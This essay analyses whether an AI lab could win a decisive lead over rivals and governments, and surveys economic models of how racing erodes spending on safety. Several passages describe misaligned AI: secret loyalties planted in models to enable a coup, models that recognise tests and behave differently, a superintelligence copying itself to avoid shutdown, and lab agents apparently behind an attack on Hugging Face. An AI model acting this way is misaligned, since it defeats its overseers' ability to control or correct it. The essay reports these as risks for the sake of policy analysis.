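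Even past the threshold, progress might come in spurts. AI is likely to be best at improvements that a computer can check quickly, such as making a program run faster. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI reduces one of them to almost nothing. Training then needs about half as much computing power as before, and that amount can't fall much further until somebody improves the other process. A lab could gain a large lead during such a spurt and lose it while stuck on the other process.

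A large lead also requires one lab to cross the threshold well before the others. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in the same month on their progress in automating research, and neither has shown that it is far ahead. If they crossed the threshold two weeks apart and AI ability then doubled every month, the first lab's AI would be only about 1.4 times as capable as the second's.

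## Whether a permanent lead would give a company power over rivals and governments

Suppose one lab's AI ends up several years ahead of every rival's. The lab can run millions of copies of what is in effect the world's best scientist, programmer or lawyer. But it has no army and no authority over anyone outside the company, and it probably rents most of its computers. To win decisively, it would have to use its AI to gain power over people who don't want to give it any.

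### From better AI to power

The lab could start by taking over markets. It could undercut every other supplier of AI workers, or stop selling them and compete with its former customers in medicine, banking and software. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that economic growth could plausibly reach tens of percent a year once robots also do physical work. If two economies start at the same size and one grows by 30 percent a year while the other grows by 2 percent, the first will be about 11 times as large as the second after ten years.

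The lab would need chips and electricity to run its AI workers, factories to make anything physical, licences to sell drugs or take deposits, and courts to enforce its contracts. A company that gets rich this way relies on its government throughout, and regulators would have years to notice and to tax the company or break it up.

Hacking would be much quicker, since it takes little besides computing power and a network connection. Aschenbrenner suggests that the first superintelligences might be able to shut down older militaries even before the AI systems were widely deployed. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. But an attacker needs a way in, armed forces keep some systems off public networks, and defenders can use AI too. An attacker that shut down a country's power grid would also not necessarily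 be able to govern the country afterwards. For a company, even the first intrusion would be a crime, so it would have to win before its own government found out.

Weapons would take longer to develop. Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition had no clear advantage in numbers. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, given how fast he expects military research to move.

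But the coalition already had its weapons, while a lab would start with only designs. It would need raw materials, factories, energy and testing grounds to produce even one squadron of drones. Aschenbrenner expects robot factories to multiply rapidly, but he admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, more than half the experts gave at least even odds that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

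Better weapons don't guarantee obedience either. In 1991 the coalition aimed only to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Mateusz points out that the United States later failed to get the government it wanted in Iraq, as it had in Vietnam and would in Afghanistan, though it was far more powerful than its opponents each time. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator could use millions of robot police and near-perfect lie detectors to prevent any revolt, but somebody would also have to build them.

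A lab might be able to get its way by persuasion instead of force. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. To use this ability on a whole country, a lab would need access to voters and officials, and enough time for elections and legislation. Rivals with persuasive models could argue the other side.

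Technology companies already lobby governments on AI. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying for a race with China comes from the industry, and they compare it to past cases in which groups with inside information and something to gain exaggerated foreign threats. A lab with the only superintelligence would have a much larger information advantage, because officials could not check its advice against anyone else's. It would still only influence the government, which could change its mind.

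### Nuclear weapons

A country with nuclear weapons can defy a much stronger one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives the example of the United States, which might win an all-out war with China but is not willing to lose a major city in the process. Superintelligence would therefore have to overcome nuclear deterrents before it gave anyone dominance over the great powers.

Aschenbrenner thinks a permanent lead could give a company power over rivals and governments. In his account, better sensors would find the submarines and mobile launchers that can now hide. Millions or billions of mouse-sized drones would cross the border unnoticed and sabotage the enemy's nuclear forces. Missile defences would shoot down any missiles the enemy still launched, with robot factories supplying thousands of interceptors for each one. He adds that superintelligence might discover something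 entirely new, such as a way to deactivate the weapons remotely.

As evidence for missile defence, he cites an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders reportedly stopped 99 percent of 300 missiles. Letting three conventional missiles through is a success, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. If a defender has a 99 percent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others, it has only about a 5 percent chance of stopping all 300. To raise that to 95 percent, it would need to be about 99.98 percent reliable against each warhead. Several layers of defence might achieve this in theory, but a single decoy that fooled every layer would invalidate the calculation. The defender also couldn't test the whole plan without starting the war.

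According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues that nuclear powers could protect their weapons with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to steal the leader's methods too soon for its lead to matter. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that people can judge the question. They compare us to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. That comparison should also make us doubt confident predictions that a superintelligence would win.

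Most of Aschenbrenner's list is hardware that someone has to build in huge quantities and place near a hostile country's forces. A company could probably do this only as a contractor to its own government, which would then control the weapons.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If one country's AI project threatens to disarm the others, they may try to sabotage it first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

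Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a form of deterrence in which a state would act against any rival that tried to dominate the world through AI. It might begin with spying and covert sabotage, go on to larger cyberattacks, and bomb the rival's data centres if nothing else worked. Each state would know that the others could do this, so none would try to dominate. The three writers think AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that this deterrence already exists. They want governments to make it more stable by agreeing on these steps in advance and building data centres away from cities.

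Critics mainly doubt that the threat is credible. Unlike a missile launch, an intelligence explosion might be hard to recognize, because the data centre could look the same as it did a month earlier. A state could strike too soon or realize too late what had happened. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China starting a war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war over a shift in the balance of power. A government might take a similar risk if it could clearly see an intelligence explosion under way.

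Foreign governments would have no reason to spare a data centre just because a company owned it. A lab close to a decisive lead would therefore need its own government to protect it from spies and air attacks, and would probably have to accept that government's terms.

### Why a race may defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman start by accepting two assumptions behind calls for an American race to superintelligence: that the first country to build it gains a decisive military advantage, and that countries understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage must also come suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene before it was complete. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes all this should also expect a race to be extremely dangerous.

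A rival that understood what was at stake might start a war by attacking the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. The leader could avoid this only if the rival did not understand superintelligence, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win the race. But a rival that did not understand superintelligence would not be racing, and a project of that size would be hard to hide. A rival that expected to win would have to be close behind, which would leave the leader no time for caution. Better security would not prevent an attack, because a rival that could not steal the research would have more reason to attack.

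Another danger is losing control of the system. An AI that could defeat every other army could also defeat the army of the country that built it. If it improved fast enough to give its owner a sudden advantage, people would have very little time to learn how to control it.

Even if the country kept control, it might lose its democracy. The few people directing the system, perhaps the heads of a single company, would have the same advantage over other citizens that their country had over its rivals. To benefit, a country would have to avoid all three dangers. If it had an independent 70 percent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding all three would be about 34 percent.

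Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In their illustration, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when

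10p > 1 + p

This is true whenever p is above one in nine, so very little trust is needed. But that threshold depends heavily on what winning alone is worth. If it were worth 9 points instead of 2, a country should hold back only if p were above one half. If it were worth more than 10, the country should race whatever it expected its rival to do. Aschenbrenner would put the value of winning much higher than Katzke and Futerman do, because he thinks a country with a healthy lead could handle the dangers.

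Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might still race if it could not rely on its rival to hold back. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build one. They propose an agreement that lets each side check whether the other is holding back.

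They write about countries, partly because they assumed that only well-resourced states could afford the first superintelligence project. That looks less certain now that Anthropic has promised to spend almost $900 billion on computing power. Labs in the same country can't bomb each other's data centres, so a race between them is less likely to cause a war directly. The dangers of losing control of a superintelligence and of giving a few people too much power would be just as great.

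### What governments can do to a lab

In 2026 the American government banned Anthropic's models from military work and later forced the company to withdraw its two best models for more than two weeks. It did both without seizing the company.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a $200 million contract, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Anthropic was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then gave its offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work.

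Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, with different results. In August a California judge found that a parallel designation under another law was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does to its product, regardless of motive (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*).

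Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has overturned rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth little more than one day of its third-quarter revenue.

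The June order threatened much more of its business. On 12 June, the government told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by disabling both models for every customer, despite its objections to the order. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other companies' models could find the same software flaws.

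Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amazon had told the government about the weakness. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic had by then agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with officials on the release of future models. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners after the White House asked it to.

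A company with a decisive strategic advantage could have ignored these orders. But in both cases Anthropic's rivals were close behind, and the Pentagon could replace Claude with another lab's model. If no other model were nearly as good, a ban would weaken the American military, and officials might prefer to accept the lab's conditions or take over the lab. As Anthropic described the June order, American employees could still have used the models for research, so a government that only controls who may use a model will not necessarily stop a lab from improving it in private.

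### How a lab could take over a government

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how AI could let a small group seize a country. Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to obey them and officials to keep the state running, and some of these people may refuse. If AI could do their jobs, the leaders would no longer need their cooperation.

A president or general could openly replace people with AI systems that obeyed him personally. A chief executive has no authority over an army, but might be able to build hidden loyalties into the models an army uses. The head of a lab could train its models to pass every test and serve customers well, but to support him in a crisis. If those models helped to train the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. Once the armed forces put the models in charge of their drones, he could command the drones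 himself. He could also keep the best systems for hacking and military planning to himself, and would need few human helpers who might report him. A permanent lead would make all this easier because nobody else would have an AI good enough to inspect the lab's models or defend against them.

The Pentagon case involved a mild version of this worry. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might change Claude so that it refused national-security work. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, but if a lab hid a loyalty in its models, the military might not discover it until it was too late.

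Restrictions on a model can also protect democracy. Katzke and Futerman want a superintelligence to refuse some orders from its operators, as soldiers should refuse illegal ones. The appeals court's ruling may let the government exclude other American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its needs, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026). If officials used that power to obtain models that never refused an order, they would reduce labs' control over the government but give more control to a president who wanted to seize power.

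A coup by a lab would still depend on mistakes by other people. The military would have to give the lab's models control of weapons, and the military could reduce the risk by using several suppliers and keeping people in command. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend checking models for secret loyalties and sharing access to the most powerful systems so that no one person can monopolize them. The plotters would also have to hide their work from the lab's staff, which would become easier as AI took over more of the research.

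### If nobody controls the system

None of these routes would give the lab power if its AI has other aims. Rendall and colleagues explain that training rewards a model for what it does, while the reasons for its behaviour remain largely unknown. A model that is waiting for a chance to pursue its own aims can earn the same rewards as one that shares its makers' aims. Testing may not reveal which is which, because frontier models can often recognize a test and sometimes behave differently when they do.

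Almost any aim would give a superintelligence a reason to avoid being switched off, and it could copy itself to other computers to make that harder. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that the AI might also send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world. If it did, the lab would lose its lead.

A lab may not know straight away that it has lost control. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI could then contain them, but it might not be able to contain a superintelligence. In the 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or more.

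In a passage that Mateusz quotes, the physicist Max Tegmark calls this kind of contest a "suicide race", because both sides lose massively if either one reaches the finish. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that officials could still accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control if they thought falling behind a rival was worse. A lab head who trusted only his own company with superintelligence might make the same choice.

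## How a decisive prize changes spending on safety, in theory

Safety work takes time and computing power that a lab could otherwise use to get ahead. How much a lab will devote to safety depends partly on what happens to the lab that comes second. Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of this choice. The models leave out most of what happens inside a real lab, but they show which assumptions lead to a dangerous race.

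### How the follower limits the leader's safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

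In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works. The term e, which they call "enmity", measures how bad it is to lose. Every team gets 0 after a disaster.

Suppose both teams know that the leader's capability is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of almost s − Δ, which is also its average payoff. If it accepts second place, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, or (1 − e) × s on average. Overtaking is worthwhile only if

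s − Δ > (1 − e) × s

This simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore raise its safety as far as Δ/e without giving the follower a reason to overtake. More safety makes its own AI more likely to work, so it chooses

s = Δ/e

or complete safety if the lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| e | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
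| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

When e is 0.4, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win, which would give it 0.3 on average. Second place gives it 0.6 half the time, which also averages 0.3, so it has nothing to gain by overtaking. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level of 0.4, which would give it 0.4 on average, compared with 0.36 for second place.

A lead of 0.2 means the follower would have to skip a fifth of all possible precautions to catch up. If skipping every precaution saved ten months, this lead would be two months. Leads at the frontier have often been about that long, so in this model a high e would force the leader to make deep cuts in safety.

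People who disagree about whether a decisive prize exists are largely disagreeing about the size of e. If half a dozen labs go on selling similar models, as Benedict Evans expects, e is small because a lab that comes second keeps most of its business. It is close to 1 if the first lab to automate its research permanently dominates the others.

The size of the prize is only part of e, however, because the model measures every outcome on a scale from disaster to victory:

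e = (value of winning − value of losing) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

Suppose a lab head values winning at 100 and losing at 0. If they value a disaster at −100, e is 0.5, and a lead of 0.2 leaves a 60 percent risk. If they value a disaster at −900, e is 0.1, and the same lead lets the leader take every precaution. A lab head can therefore believe in a decisive prize and still not want to race for it, if they fear disaster enough.

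The formula also applies to ordinary companies. A company that goes bankrupt after losing a commercial race is worth nothing to its owners, so a disaster can't make it worth less. If the owners care only about their money, e is 1 even without a decisive prize.

All the teams in the model have the same e, but the calculation depends only on the follower's value. A leader that expects an ordinary market would still have to cut safety if its closest rival thought second place was worthless.

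### What teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also compare what happens when teams know more or less about one another. They assume that each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is 1, the difference between the best and worst possible teams is worth as much as skipping every precaution. Their formulas then give these risks of disaster:

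| Whose capability each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own. When teams know everyone's capability, the winner cuts back on safety whenever the second team is close behind. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk. Frontier labs are closest to the bottom row, where teams know everyone's capability, because public tests show roughly where each lab stands.

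More teams usually mean more danger, partly because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The average lead is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. But more teams can reduce the danger when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. If μ is 5 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. This is because only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is seldom weak.

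*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result with a model of firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they put some of the extra into safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. That would reduce the pressure to hurry, but it would also leave fewer people in control of a very powerful technology.

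### Separating the prize from the shared danger

Labs in a race have two reasons to go too fast. They want to win a prize before their rivals do, and each bears only part of the danger its speed creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to work out how much each reason contributes to the excess speed.

The model begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each decide how much of their computing power to use for capability research. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. The labs can therefore make development safer mainly by slowing it down, which gives safety researchers more time to learn. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

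If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth three times as much as the business each lab keeps whether or not it wins. Finishing early improves a lab's chances but doesn't guarantee the prize. A lab that is a year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins it 55 percent of the time. This prize is much weaker than a decisive one because the losing labs stay in business and a lab can win without finishing first.

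Gan measures danger as hazard, which for small amounts is close to the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a lab could finish a month earlier. It would receive its money sooner, which is worth 0.25 percent of its expected value, and its better chance at the prize would be worth another 2.5 percent. It bears a third of the hazard it adds. It therefore hurries unless that extra month of speed adds more hazard than

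3 × (0.25% + 2.5%) = 8.25%

A common rule for all three labs would be based on the whole hazard and leave out the prize, since one of them will win it anyway. Under that rule, the labs would accept a month's delay whenever it removed more than 0.25 percent of the hazard. A racing lab would accept the same delay only if it removed 33 times as much.

| | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
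|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing for the prize, but each lab counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for finishing first, but each lab counts only a third of its hazard | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If the prize is worth only as much as one lab's ordinary business, the labs put about 8 percent of their computing power into capability research and the risk falls to 49 percent. If it is worth nine times that business, they put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk rises to 81 percent.

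How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after labs are made to count all the hazard they add. Removing the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Removing it second accounts for only 39 percent of the improvement. The average is 65 percent. The contest and the uncounted hazard reinforce each other, because a lab that bears only a third of the hazard will accept three times as much of it for the same chance at the prize.

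These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and then set the contest to be just strong enough for racing labs to choose the assumed speed. The result therefore shows how strongly labs would have to care about finishing first if they were going that fast, but it can't be evidence that real labs are racing for a prize.

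If the probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest's average share of the improvement falls from 65 to 44 percent. If it is below about 12 percent, the labs in the model would move at the assumed speed even without a contest, because they want their money sooner and bear only part of the danger.

The 69-month figure depends on how quickly safety research progresses. Gan assumes that a year of research cuts the hazard of every later stage by almost two-thirds. If safety researchers learned nothing, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. A rule that could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months would reduce the risk only to 47 percent.

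The model also leaves out the income labs earn from customers during the race, although real labs use it to pay for research. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the simulation code, then checked the results.

Spending more on safety doesn't remove the labs' reason to hurry. When every lab in Gan's model must use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, the labs raise the share they use for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4 percent. In this model, audits like those in the White House Accord of September 2026 could therefore reduce the risk without slowing the race.

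### One careful lab, or labs that publish everything

A lab that slows down alone may let others take the lead. If one of Gan's three labs cuts capability research to the 0.06 percent that a common rule would set, its two rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule would achieve. Labs also wouldn't keep to the rule as a voluntary pledge, because each could gain by breaking it.

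The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors found that if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, the rivals' reaction depends on how much the prize matters to them. One lab's restraint improves its rivals' chances of winning it. If the prize makes up most of what they could gain, they have proportionally less to win by hurrying, so they slow down. If their ordinary businesses matter more, a small act of restraint by one lab makes them speed up.

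Gan finds that complete openness would work as well as a common rule. If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, no lab could get ahead, so finishing first would no longer bring a reward. Each lab's research would also move all the labs forward together, so each lab would weigh the whole danger against the benefit of an earlier finish. The labs would then voluntarily slow down to the pace of the common rule.

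In practice, a lab that waits three months before publishing has a three-month head start, and it can keep its best discoveries secret. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published research too. It also assumes that danger comes from the labs' own work, so it is little help in assessing the risk that terrorists or criminals might use what the labs published.

### Whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race

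Many people assume that companies would stop racing if the possible disaster were bad enough. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it might make no difference. Suppose a lab is sure that its rival will deploy a dangerous AI. Let W be the value of getting there first, L the value of coming second, D the damage from a catastrophe, and p its probability. In a simplified version of the argument, the lab gains from deploying first by

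(W − pD) − (L − pD) = W − L

The lab would suffer the catastrophe whether it races or waits, so the danger gives it no reason to wait, even if it would lose everything it owns. Tan also expects smaller disasters to be poor warnings, since they leave the prize for finishing first intact.

This conclusion holds only if the lab's actions don't affect p. In the models by Armstrong and Gan, a lab that hurries makes a catastrophe more likely, so a worse catastrophe gives it some reason to slow down. But that reason can be weak if rivals have already created most of the danger.

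An invented example shows why a lab might join a race that it wishes nobody had started. Two labs are already racing, with a 20 percent chance of catastrophe. If a third lab joins, the chance rises to 22 percent, and the third lab has a one-in-three chance of a prize worth 30 if there is no catastrophe. A catastrophe would be worth −150 to the third lab whether or not it took part. On average, staying out is worth −30 and joining is worth about −25, so the lab joins, although it would prefer no race, which is worth 0. Dziuda says of firms in this position that "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms behave this way once the market has more than a certain number of them.

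The theory also explains why a lab might sincerely ask for regulation while continuing to race. A rule that slowed every lab would make each one better off, even if its owners cared only about profit.

Fear has more effect if labs can watch one another and respond. In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed at any time, and safety knowledge advances steadily at a rate g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger as long as neither firm gets ahead of safety. A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own progress and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If h is the hazard from racing, the outcome depends on two cutoffs:

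- If h is below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms race. Both of them expect to earn more that way, even after allowing for the danger.
- If h is above (1 − g) × α, permanent racing is no longer stable. The danger is so high that a firm gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival keeps going.
- Between the cutoffs, the firms may race or keep pace with safety. Each would prefer that both slowed down, but neither wants to slow down alone.

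In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one-half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. They set the hazard at 0.9, between the two cutoffs, where the firms may either race or keep to the slower pace. The firms can keep to the slower pace because each knows that if it cheated, the other would start racing. Faster progress in safety lowers both cutoffs, because the firms then give up less by waiting for it.

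The two firms in this model race when they think the danger is low, even though there is no decisive prize and their profits rise and fall gradually with capability.

Secrecy makes the slower pace harder to maintain. If a firm can hide its newest models for six months and safety progresses at half the firm's top speed, cheating gives it a lead of three months of full-speed work before its rival notices. When the danger is moderate, cooperation holds only if this delay is no longer than a certain limit. Fudenberg and Koh therefore favour letting outside evaluators track what labs have built but not yet released.

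This result differs from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams are safest when they know nothing about one another, because the teams in their model set their safety levels once and can use information about rivals only to compete. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can also use it to check that a rival is keeping to the slower pace. Better information about rivals may therefore be dangerous until labs can respond to each other's restraint, and useful afterwards.

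Models of states reach similar conclusions. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that can each develop AGI at a normal pace or accelerate by giving less attention to risk. In the model, exactly one country succeeds. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of accelerating, both are likely to accelerate, even when both would be better off holding back. If the risk is greater, they might still accelerate, but an agreement to hold back becomes more stable.

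Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a country would pause superintelligence development out of self-interest. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both countries race when they are close together in the race and the winner's advantage is large compared with the harm from a catastrophe. Both pause when that harm is large enough. In between, each may be willing to pause only if it trusts the other to do the same, or the leader may pause while the country behind tries to overtake it. If the winner's advantage is smaller, a pause becomes possible at a lower level of harm.

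Roussel and colleagues think a pause is becoming more likely because experts and the public are increasingly worried about losing control of AI. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Their result applies better to states than to labs, since a government can stop every lab on its territory while a lab can stop only itself.

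### What customers and courts reward

Tan proposes two ways to end a race that fear alone would not stop. Labs could promise in advance to share the prize, which would make second place less bad. Governments could also make a lab pay for the harm its AI causes. With two competitors, the payment would have to cover the damage to both. Customers and courts already put some pressure of this kind on labs, without any special agreement.

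Ordinary competition rewards a company for preventing common accidents. Suppose a coding agent deletes a bank's records about once a year. The bank can see what happened, sue the lab and switch to a competitor, and other banks will hear about it. The lab can also count such accidents to see whether its precautions work. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, finds that customers and liability law together give companies fairly good reasons to prevent small accidents and harm to their own customers.

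They work much less well for rare disasters that harm people who never bought the product. Those people can't switch to another lab, and the lab's customers may not notice that it has skipped a precaution. An accident expected once in 200 years has only about a 2.5 percent chance of happening during a chief executive's five-year tenure, while the money saved by ignoring it appears in the accounts immediately.

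A company also can't pay more than it owns. A precaution might cost $20 billion and remove a 1 percent chance of an accident causing $10 trillion of damage. On average it would prevent $100 billion of damage, so it would be well worth buying. But a lab worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's valuation at its listing, can lose no more than that. Its own average loss from the accident would be $15 billion, so it would save money by skipping the precaution. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because a court could not collect the full damages from it, or any damages if the accident killed everyone.

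Reputation has a similar weakness. An AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would damage the reputation of every lab, including careful ones, so each lab has less reason to prevent it than the industry as a whole does. Safety research can also be a poor investment for a single company, because the company pays the whole cost of a discovery that its competitors may then use. Trout adds that young companies with optimistic founders are especially likely to underestimate rare risks, and that the hope of a government rescue further reduces the losses they expect to bear from such risks.

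Society should be willing to spend far more on safety than these incentives would produce. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) starts from how much people pay to avoid other dangers. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per head. In most of the cases Jones considers, this would justify spending at least 1 percent of national output every year to reduce the risk from AI, even without counting future generations. For the United States, that is roughly $300 billion a year, about twice what Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning in late 2026.

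The calculation treats a lab as a business with money to lose. The people who run it could also die in a catastrophe, and many of them say they care about everyone else. That should make them more careful than a judgment-proof company, but only if they think the danger is real and that their own caution would reduce it.

Insurance could make labs pay for more of the risk they create. An insurer can charge a careless lab more, inspect its work or refuse to cover it. But insurance can also make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. The insurer therefore has to watch closely. Trout wants governments to require the largest AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that the developers own together. Each lab would then help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to care how safe they are.

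This could work well in a race for market share. It would do much less in a race for a decisive prize, because a lab that expected to be able to ignore the courts would not slow down for fear of a lawsuit or a higher insurance premium.

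## What the labs have done about safety under competition

In the theoretical models, labs cut back on safety when they are close together and badly want to finish first. Real labs have done some of this by dropping promises and shortening tests. But since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have also delayed work on their best models, which a lab that cared only about finishing first would try to avoid.

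### Broken pledges and shorter tests

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new Superalignment team, which had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. Ten months later both leaders of the team, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to its promised share, citing about half a dozen people who knew the team's work.

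The pledge would have mattered less each year even if OpenAI had kept it, because it covered a fixed stock of chips. If a lab's computing power grows tenfold, 20 percent of the original amount is 2 percent of the new total.

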